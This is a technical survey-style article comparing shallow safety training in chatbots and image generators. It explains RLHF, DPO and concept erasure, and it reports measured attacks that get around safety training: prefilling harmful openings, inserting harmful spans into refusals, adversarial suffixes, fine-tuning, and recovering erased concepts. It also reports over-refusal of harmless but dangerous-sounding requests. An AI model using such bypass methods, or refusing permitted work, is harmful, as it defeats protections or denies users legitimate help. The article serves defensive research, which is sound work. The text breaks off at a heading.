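# Shallow Safety in Language Models and Image Generators: What the Two Share

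## How safety is trained into language models and image generators

Safety training is any change to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, that aims to stop harmful outputs. It does not include filters outside the model that block prompts or results. Safety training is shallow when it changes only a small or early part of how the model produces its output and leaves the harmful ability in place. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in chatbots in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone chooses the first words of its answer or trains it a little further. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written prompts, fail in ways that look similar. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on what safety training does inside each kind of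 model, and the two produce their output in very different ways.

### Language models: from prediction to refusal

An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is therefore a product with one factor for each position $t$:

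$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting the weights $\theta$ to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text well but seldom refuses a request. When Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma-7B 85.4%. The chat versions, which had been through safety training, did so 0% and 2.1% of the time.

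What happens in between mostly follows a recipe that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its account of the InstructGPT models. Contractors, about 40 of them, wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these with the same next-token objective (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step the language model wrote its own answers, and reinforcement learning shifted its weights to raise this quantity:

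$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second compares the answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the supervised model it started from. Averaged over the answers of the model being trained, the second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the supervised model. OpenAI added the penalty to stop the model from over-optimizing a reward model that only approximates human judgment.

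During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. Developers have since used the same methods to train refusals, with demonstrations that decline requests and preferences that rank declining above complying. Many now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, still measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Penalizing distance from that copy would be expected to favor small changes, and Qi and colleagues did find most of the change in the first few tokens of the answer.

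### Image generators: from noise to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it from the whole picture at once, so its output has no equivalent of a language model's first word. Most safety experiments use Stable Diffusion, which has three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into a list of vectors (text embeddings), a denoiser that removes noise from a compressed version of the image (the latent $z$), and a decoder that converts the result into pixels.

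To train the denoiser, the developer takes a captioned image, compresses it, mixes in a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$ and has the network guess the noise. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z_t,\,t,\,c,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The network takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the caption $c$ and the noise level $t$, and predicts the added noise. Training penalizes the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise. A network that can do this at every noise level can also generate images. It starts with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes part of it, and repeats, commonly for about 50 steps.

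The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. At each of them, every region of the unfinished picture compares itself with the prompt's tokens and takes in a weighted mix of their vectors. That alone gives weak obedience to the prompt, so most systems add classifier-free guidance. The denoiser runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

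$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right],\qquad \alpha>1$$

The bracket isolates what the prompt contributes. A typical $\alpha$ is 7.5.

### Erasing a concept

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, which anyone with the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU hours, but it still generated nudity. Gandikota and colleagues proposed changing the weights of the finished model instead, using a method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) that needs only the name of the unwanted concept, not any images.

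Their aim is a model that generates an image $x$ with the original probability, divided by how strongly the original model associates that image with concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The asterisk marks a frozen copy of the original weights. Bayes' rule and the link between noise predictions and gradients of log-probability turn this wish into a training target:

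$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;e_0-\eta\,(e_c-e_0)$$

The left side is the noise that the copy in training predicts when given a partly denoised image $x_t$ and the concept's name. On the right, $e_0$ is the noise that the frozen copy predicts for the same image with no prompt, and $e_c$ is what it predicts when given the concept's name. The difference between them is the concept's contribution, which classifier-free guidance amplifies and the minus sign here reverses. The strength of the reversal is set by $\eta$. A thousand updates are enough. In each one, the copy in training generates a partly denoised image of the concept, the frozen copy makes its two predictions, and the update moves the trained copy's prediction toward their combination on the right side.

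If the prediction without a prompt has not shifted, substituting the target into the guidance formula gives a guided prediction equal to the unprompted one minus $\alpha\eta$ times the concept's contribution. Asking for the concept now moves the image away from it, and stronger guidance, which used to strengthen the concept, pushes the image further away. To do this, the trained copy arguably has to retain information about where the concept lies.

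ESD comes in two forms. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the prompt naming the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the layers outside cross-attention and works more globally, which suits erasing nudity, since many prompts that lead to nudity never mention it. On 4,703 test prompts, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stronger erasure removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. At $\eta=1$ the method removed 83% of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on those pictures by 7%, while at $\eta=10$ it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. The method erased some objects only partly. The classifier still recognized 54.2% of "church" images after erasure, against 73.8% before, and in some of them the method had removed the crosses but kept the building.

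Other erasure methods follow the same general procedure but change the target. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to map the erased concept to something unrelated, another method maps it to what the model generates for an empty prompt, and a third maps it to a broader "anchor" concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) treats most fine-tuning methods as variants of one operation, matching the prediction for the erased concept to the prediction for some other target.

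ESD is old for this field, but researchers still use it as a baseline. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares against it, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) compares against both ESD and a method that adapts ESD's loss to flow-matching generators. These newer generators predict a velocity, the direction in which the image should move, instead of the noise that older models predict. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) recasts erasure in flow-matching generators as reward optimization, which brings it closer to how developers train chatbots.

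### Preferring the safe picture

DPO carries over to images more directly. A diffusion model cannot easily compute the probability of a finished picture, so the image version uses the noise-prediction loss as a stand-in. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the loss of the model in training on image $x$ minus the loss of the frozen reference model on the same image. Then, for a preferred image $x^+$ and a rejected image $x^-$,

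$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(-\beta\left[\Delta(x^+)-\Delta(x^-)\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model gets better than the reference at denoising the preferred image and worse at denoising the rejected one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the pairs automatically for *AlignGuard*, a method first released as SafetyDPO. A language model wrote prompts about 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, then rewrote each prompt without the harmful element, and the image generator produced an image for each version. Training applies the DPO loss once for each prompt and favors the safe image both times. Favoring it for the unsafe prompt teaches the model to disregard part of what the user asked for, while favoring it for the safe prompt protects ordinary use. Each category gets its own LoRA, a small low-rank add-on to the weights,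 and a merging step combines the seven.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard reduced the share of unsafe images from 0.51 to 0.07 on held-out prompts from the same dataset, and from 0.36 to 0.11 on an outside set of human-written prompts. ESD-u reached 0.22 and 0.25. The comparison somewhat favors AlignGuard, because Liu and colleagues could give ESD only the seven category names; ESD collapsed when they gave it all 723 concepts.

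Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* that erasing a concept by name is inadequate. Removing "nudity" leaves "naked" and many indirect phrasings, and the model learns to misinterpret the prompt while retaining the visual knowledge. Their method, DUO, therefore trains on pairs of unsafe and safe images and does not change the cross-attention layers. To make a pair, they generate an unsafe image, add noise to it, and denoise it while steering away from the unsafe concept. This changes the unsafe part of the image but keeps the pose and background.

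DUO's derivation begins with the same formula as InstructGPT's last step, a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. ESD has no such explicit penalty. In practice the penalty did not protect ordinary images well enough, so Park and colleagues added a term that keeps the prediction at pure noise, where generation begins, close to the original model's. DUO therefore leaves the first denoising step nearly unchanged and has to change later steps instead, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues observed in text. DUO blocked nearly 90% of attempts to produce nudity with several attack methods. Violence was harder to block, and Park and colleagues had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror.

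### Refusing and substituting

A chatbot can refuse a request in text. Its refusals are usually short and similar from one request to the next, and pretraining has already taught the model how such sentences continue. An image generator cannot refuse this way because its denoising steps produce a picture whatever the prompt, so safety training has to determine what the model draws instead of what was requested.

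Liu and colleagues tested image equivalents of a refusal. As the preferred output for unsafe prompts, they replaced the matched safe image with either a plain black image or an unsafe image with a warning sign over it. The share of unsafe outputs was 0.21 with the black image and 0.16 with the warning sign, compared with 0.07 with the matched safe image. The black image also made ordinary pictures worse. Its FID, a distance between generated and real images where lower is better, was 85.4, compared with 71.0 for the matched image. The warning sign did not have this effect, and it may have been less effective than the matched image partly because the unsafe image remained underneath. Stock refusals work well enough in text, but here they did worse than a tailored replacement.

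Substitution also makes it harder to tell whether erasure has worked, whereas a refusal is easy to recognize. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out two possible explanations when an erased model produces a landscape for the prompt "dog". The model may have lost its knowledge of what a dog looks like, since diffusion models produce coherent images even for strings of random letters. Or it may retain that knowledge, with generation steered away from dogs.

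The contrast between the two modalities has softened since 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much safe help as a request allows. The older o3 model, trained on refusals, fully answered a neutrally worded question about firing circuits for fireworks but refused the same question in blunter words. The newer training scores the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. Helpfulness and safety each get a score from 0 to 1, and the two are multiplied, so an unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is. A model can then score well by offering general guidance or an alternative, which is a kind of substitution. In a controlled comparison, this training improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. Models still refuse the worst requests outright,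 and *ALTSTEER* (2026), which criticizes refusal-centered training as shallow and brittle, still aims to keep the refusal boundary while making the reply more constructive.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

Researchers use the word "shallow" for at least four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Qi and colleagues say that depth may have several dimensions.

Safety training may change mainly the start of an answer. Researchers can measure how far into the answer the change extends, token by token, and training can alter this depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version on three models, using a score for how strongly training suppresses unsafe text. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average score was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The natural counterpart in an image generator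 is the early denoising steps, though each step affects the whole image, whereas a token fills only one place in the text.

A low-rank add-on (LoRA) may be enough to carry the safety behavior. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained ESD with a LoRA and also by training all the weights. With the LoRA, 3.9% of test images were still unsafe, compared with 9.2% when all the weights were trained. However, the LoRA version lost its safety behavior more easily under later fine-tuning.

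Safety may be narrow in a model's activations, meaning that the model's internal response to harm sits in a few places or directions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through an answer. A linear classifier reading the model's internal state could tell harmful from harmless text far more clearly at those tokens than at the tokens of the answer itself. This shows where the signal can be read, but testing whether refusals depend on it requires removing it and checking whether the model still refuses.

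Erasing a concept from an image generator can leave the ability to produce it intact. Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, where the model retains knowledge of a concept but is guided away from generating it, from removal, where that knowledge is gone. After erasure with ESD-x, a classifier found the erased concept in 3.6% of images from ordinary prompts. When the researchers searched for an input that would bring the concept back, the figure rose to 65.9%. Training the model directly to make the concept less likely held the rate at 0.6% in both tests, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, compared with 71.3% for ESD-x.

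ESD-u can change every layer outside cross-attention, so it is not restricted to a small part of the network, but the same search still recovered the erased concept in 31.8% of images. An ability is more likely to survive a narrow or early change, but a broad change does not guarantee its removal.

### How researchers score harm

To test language models, Qi and colleagues use the 330 instructions of the HEx-PHI benchmark, which cover 11 kinds of harmful use. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as harmful. They call the share of harmful answers the harmfulness rate when the model is not under attack and the attack success rate when it is. Yuan and colleagues instead drew about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model label each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's content policy.

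For images, the judge is usually a classifier. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 detects inappropriate content more broadly. The choice of classifier matters a great deal. On the 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), Gandikota and colleagues used NudeNet and counted 796 offending images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 17%. On the same prompts, Liu and colleagues combined NudeNet with Q16 and reported 36% for version 1.5. For violence, Park and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether an image might offend, threaten or cause anxiety, which is a much lower bar than a score of 5 out of 5. Lu and colleagues, whose erased concepts include everyday objects, use a classifier to check whether the object is present.

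Detectors also make mistakes. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, dropped Q16 as unreliable and paired NudeNet with a newer classifier, LLaVA-Guard. On 250 images labeled by majority vote of three people, the pair wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe images and missed about 11% of the harmful ones. With errors this large, a difference of a few percentage points between two erased models may mean little.

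A 50% attack success rate in text and a 50% share of unsafe images measure different things. HEx-PHI prompts directly request harmful help, while many I2P prompts contain no explicit term, so even an image model without safety training has a lower baseline rate. A text answer must also be harmful as a whole to get the top score, whereas NudeNet flags an image for a single exposed body part. Image scoring checks only whether the unwanted content is absent, so a ruined image passes. Under one attack on DUO, the model produced completely corrupted images, which counted as successful defenses. It is sounder to compare each model before and after a given intervention, using one judge and one set of prompts, and then compare the directions of those changes in text and in images.

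## Why language-model safety sits in the first few output tokens

For a language model, the natural before-and-after comparison is between a chat model and the pretrained model it came from, one output token at a time. Qi and colleagues made this comparison for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They took the 330 harmful instructions of HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. Both models then read the instruction $x$ and the first $t-1$ tokens of that answer, and Qi and colleagues measured how far apart their predictions for token $t$ were:

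$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This is the KL divergence at a single position. The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, "aligned" marks the chat model and "base" the pretrained one, and the result is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. As an example, take a vocabulary of two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.9. If the chat model gives it 0.02 and the base model 0.01, the divergence is about 0.004.

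In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it with about the same probabilities as a model without safety training.

### A refusal needs only an opening

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". To test the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues had the pretrained models start their answers with a refusal phrase and then continue freely. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

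| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these phrases, a model with no safety training comes close to the chat versions' 0% and 2.1%. The pretrained model can already complete a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can do well on this benchmark by making a few opening words more likely. The model still has to learn when to use them, because forcing them into every response would make it refuse harmless requests too.

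This test shows that the shortcut exists, and prefilling shows that the chat models depend on it. Prefilling fixes the first part of an answer and lets the model continue from there. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the chat models with the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly with $k$, from near zero to over 50%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, and Anthropic's interface for Claude also supported prefilling at the time.

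Other attacks exploit the same weakness less directly. Many methods that search for an adversarial suffix to a prompt maximize the probability of an affirmative opening. Sampling many answers under unusual settings sometimes produces one that doesn't start with a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning also changes the first few output tokens most.

### What the training data leave out

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to both stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't naturally write answers that start to explain a break-in and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would write after one. Neither stage's training objective includes a term for how far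 into an answer the safety should extend.

Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on preference data truncated at various points. They found that the signal separating preferred from rejected answers is often concentrated in the early tokens.

These explanations account for why safety training doesn't teach models to stop partway through a harmful answer. They are less helpful in explaining why the later tokens of a refusal change the model so little. A typical Llama-2 refusal runs to more than 300 tokens, and supervised training teaches the model to imitate all of them.

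### Confidence and the vanishing gradient

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by how predictable the rest of an answer becomes once it has begun. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of answers if, for every answer and every small number $\epsilon>0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model is almost certain of each next token:

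$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

The condition covers refusals and harmful answers alike. Whichever way the answer starts, the base model expects it to carry on that way.

The next step concerns the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores $z$ (its logits) into probabilities $p$. A matrix $A$ describes how much each probability moves when each logit moves:

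$$A=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

All of its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so squaring the matrix cannot increase its trace. If $p_y$ is the probability of the token that actually comes next, this gives

$$\lVert A\rVert_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(A^2)\le \mathrm{tr}(A)=1-\sum_i p_i^2\le 1-p_y^2<2\epsilon$$

The norm on the left is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the probabilities to the weights is at most the norm of $A$ times the sensitivity of the logits to the weights. If a constant $C$ bounds the latter, then

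$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\rVert<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

In a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, let $g$ be the logit of the token in the training data minus the logit of the other token. The token in the training data then has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-g})$. The training loss is $-\log p$. Its gradient with respect to $g$ has size $1-p$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $g$ is $p(1-p)$. The last column shows $p$ after one gradient step of size 1 on $g$.

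| Probability $p$ before | Gradient $1-p$ | Sensitivity $p(1-p)$ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.120 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.622 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.909 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 |

The first row resembles the opening of a refusal, to which the base model assigns a low probability. The last row resembles the fiftieth word of the same refusal, which the preceding words almost determine. The same training step moves the first probability by 0.07 and the last by 0.0001, roughly 700 times less. At $p=0.99$ the norm of $A$ is about 0.02, well below the bound of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}\approx 0.14$.

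Late tokens in an answer therefore contribute little to the gradient, under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the update caused by the early tokens barely changes the late predictions. After one step, the late predictions are only slightly less confident, so the same argument applies to the next step. Lyu and colleagues extend this argument to a fixed number of steps and prove that the late predictions end up close to the base model's. Prefilling works because these include the predictions partway through a harmful answer.

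Real models meet the definition only loosely. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. It rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off around 0.5 instead of near 1. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because many wordings would do. But under the gradient formula, an average probability of 0.5 still leaves an average push of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, half the maximum, and a long refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough to limit the total distance the weights travel, which by itself keeps the model near its starting point. The mathematics gives a good reason for training to favor the opening, but at the measured probabilities it does not explain why later tokens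 should change almost not at all.

The example also shows how the theorem fits with the gaps in the training data. Late positions are hard to change only while the data match what the model already predicts. Suppose the model is partway through a harmful answer and gives a refusing token a probability of 0.01. If the training data contain a refusal at that point, the gradient is 0.99, nearly as large as it can be. Training on answers that turn from harm to refusal uses these large gradients.

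### Incomplete learning and the harm horizon

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training is shallow because early tokens provide more training signal than late ones. In their account, an early token influences every later prediction, so the weights behind it receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. Late tokens also depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the signal further. As a result, safety training changes the opening of a response thoroughly but the rest only partly.

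As evidence, Bach and colleagues counted what they call base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. At the first three positions, they counted 45 after harmful requests with a forced opening and 30 after ordinary requests. From about the fifteenth position onward, the counts were 35 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts are difficult to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so the base model must favor some tokens wherever the two models differ, even after complete training. For this analysis, Bach and colleagues also paired the Llama-3.1 base model with the Llama-3 chat model, so part of the gap between the models may come from the change of version.

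An intervention by Bach and colleagues gives stronger support. At every step, they ran the base and safety-trained models side by side and lowered the logits of tokens the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of four-token prefilling from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most tests of general ability changed little. Divergence from the base model normally fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on; with the intervention, it fell from 10 to 6. Amplifying the difference between the models can help only if that difference already favors safety, so safety training must have had a usable effect beyond the fourth token. The tokens just after the fourth may still count as the opening, however, and the result would be stronger evidence of depth if it held after fifty tokens.

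The two accounts make different predictions about surprising tokens late in an answer, such as a refusal that interrupts a long harmful passage. Such a refusal should be easy to learn if predictability weakens the signal, but hard to learn without some special correction if position does. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with the ordinary supervised loss on refusals that came after 50 harmful tokens, and the success of 50-token prefilling fell to 9.0%, compared with 80.4% for a version trained on normal refusals. Bach and colleagues also found that recovery examples of this kind lowered prefilling success on the same chat model from 23.0% to 0.8%, almost matching the 0.5% of their method, which penalizes base-favored tokens directly. Position may still weaken the signal somewhat, but it was not much of an obstacle once the training examples included unexpected late refusals.

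The two accounts also differ on training unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues' account implies that any fine-tuning should change late tokens less, while Lyu and colleagues' account implies that this effect should disappear when the late tokens are hard to guess, as in a list of unfamiliar facts. A direct test would compare gradients for predictable and surprising tokens at the same position. Qi and colleagues' measurements during harmful fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two accounts, because the earliest tokens were also the most surprising.

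A third explanation applies to reinforcement learning, where the model gets one score for a whole answer. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that minimizes expected harm plus a KL penalty for leaving the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t\mid y_{<t}}\!\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

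A position matters only if the choice of token there changes the answer's expected harm. Suppose opening with "I cannot" brings expected harm to zero and opening with "Sure" brings it to one. No later token can then change the expected harm, so every later covariance is zero and training has no signal at those positions. Young calls the last position that still affects harm the harm horizon.

On this view, shallow safety is the best solution to the objective as written, and more data or longer training would not deepen it. This conclusion assumes that harm is settled early in the answer. If an answer could still turn into a refusal at the thirtieth token, the horizon is later, but training cannot reward that turn if the model never makes it on its own. Unlike Lyu and colleagues' argument, Young's also distinguishes how hard a word is to predict from whether it affects harm. If a late word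 is hard to predict but irrelevant to harm, supervised training would produce a gradient for it, while training on a harm score would not.

### A harmful span late in a refusal

A model already deep into a refusal can still be made to give a harmful answer, which suggests that the short reach of safety training is not the only problem. Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal off at a random point, added a short harmful span and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then gave harmful answers in over 75% of cases. Longer spans generally worked better, but ten tokens were often enough. Like prefilling, the test requires control over the model's output.

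They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways: on ordinary refusals, on refusals that follow a harmful opening, and on refusals that follow a harmful span inserted at a random point. For the third, they tried 32 insertion points in each refusal and used the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The table gives attack success rates for harmful spans of 25 and 100 tokens.

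| Further training | Inserted span, 25 / 100 tokens | Prefilled opening, 25 / 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% / 85.8% | 75.3% / 84.3% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 18.4% / 34.3% | 3.8% / 20.9% |
| Refusal after an inserted span | 2.7% / 5.9% | 6.5% / 21.2% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is an incomplete goal, and that a model should learn to stop a harmful continuation wherever it begins. Their results support the claim that depth is incomplete better than their further remark that training on harmful openings transfers poorly to insertions. That training eliminated about three quarters of the successes with 25-token spans, even though it included no insertions. A substantial share still succeeded, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 18.3% of short insertions and 35.3% of long ones succeeded after the same training.

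Each kind of training protected best against the situations it had included. Training Gemma-2-9b-it on insertions reduced their success rate to between 0.3% and 6.6%, but prefilling succeeded more often than it did after training on openings, at every length tested. With 25-token openings, prefilling succeeded 13.8% of the time after training on insertions and 7.1% after training on openings.

The KL curve is measured only on answers that are harmful from the first word, where distance from the start is a fair measure of safety. Inserting harmful text after a refusal puts the model in a state the curve doesn't cover. The text just before the next token appears to matter more than the number of tokens so far. Depth is still a useful measure of what safety training changed, but a model with a deep curve can still fail in states that weren't measured.

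### Measurements on newer models

Newer open-weight models still have this problem. Bach and colleagues forced four chat models to begin their responses with the mild, stock affirmative openings from the AdvBench test set. The attack succeeded 23.0% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% on Qwen-3-8B. Their method, which further trains the chat model to suppress tokens that the base model favors, reduced the success rate to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B but only to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

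The staged version of DPO in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* had more effect deep in an answer than standard DPO did. It sorts preference pairs from easy to hard, trains in three stages and resets the reference model after each one. The measurement behind that result differs from the KL divergence, because it follows only the tokens of an actual unsafe answer:

$$\delta(t)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

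"Before" and "after" refer to safety training, and a positive value means the training has made the unsafe token less likely. Kumar, Smith and Yadav averaged this value over 200 unsafe answers, up to the 128th token, for Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. They started from copies of the models with the built-in refusals already removed by others, so all the safety they measured came from their own training. Total suppression over the answer was about three times larger with the staged version, and prefilling succeeded less often on every model.

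| Model | Prefilling success, standard DPO | Prefilling success, staged DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Even standard DPO, the baseline, scored 3.3 between the 20th and 100th tokens, which means a typical unsafe token there became about 27 times less likely than before training, if the logarithms are natural. Training had clearly changed late predictions, contrary to the strict form of Lyu and colleagues' theorem, which covers DPO but assumes near-certain predictions and a short path of training. Yet prefilling still succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen3-8B. A model can become much less likely to produce one harmful wording and still produce another, so making given tokens less likely doesn't ensure that the model stops a harmful answer.

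Young also warns that the KL divergence at later positions can be well above zero without the model being any likelier to refuse. All positions in a language model share the same weights, so an update that improves the opening will disturb later predictions too. In addition to the KL curve, Young recommends measuring the probability of a refusing token after harmful text at several depths.

The warning applies to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer and so have many more positions at which safety can fade. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that the divergence in two earlier safety-trained models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, was either low throughout the chain or declined steadily along it. The paper's training method kept it higher over the whole chain. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains safety through the model's reasoning with rewards that a program can check,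 also found a high and sustained divergence on safety prompts, but a very low one on general prompts. This contrast makes an accidental disturbance less likely, since that would be expected to affect general prompts too. A behavioral test is still needed to establish that the model would recover from harmful text in the middle of its reasoning.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short opening span governs the rest of the answer and try to fill it with reasoning instead of an apology. Their model writes a brief assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct decision at the end of a conversation. When they compared the model before and after this training, given the same instructions, the divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during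 the reply. Safety training still had its main effect early in the output, but the effect covered a passage of reasoning instead of a stock phrase.

The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Averaged over five tests of such attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Removing the decision line did more damage than any other change that Ma and colleagues tried. The method also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 10.0% to 20.4% on the Llama model and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen3-8B. When the researchers overwrote the decision by hand, the reply became safer or less safe to match. An early decision can therefore protect a model whose users control only their own messages, but someone who can write into the model's output can change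 the decision.

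## Language models that write by denoising

An autoregressive model writes the first word of its answer first, so tests on such models cannot show whether safety depends on the start of the text or the start of the writing process. These can differ in a diffusion language model. It starts with an answer made entirely of masks, or blank placeholders, and fills them in over many denoising steps, in any order, so it can write the last word first.

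### How masks become text

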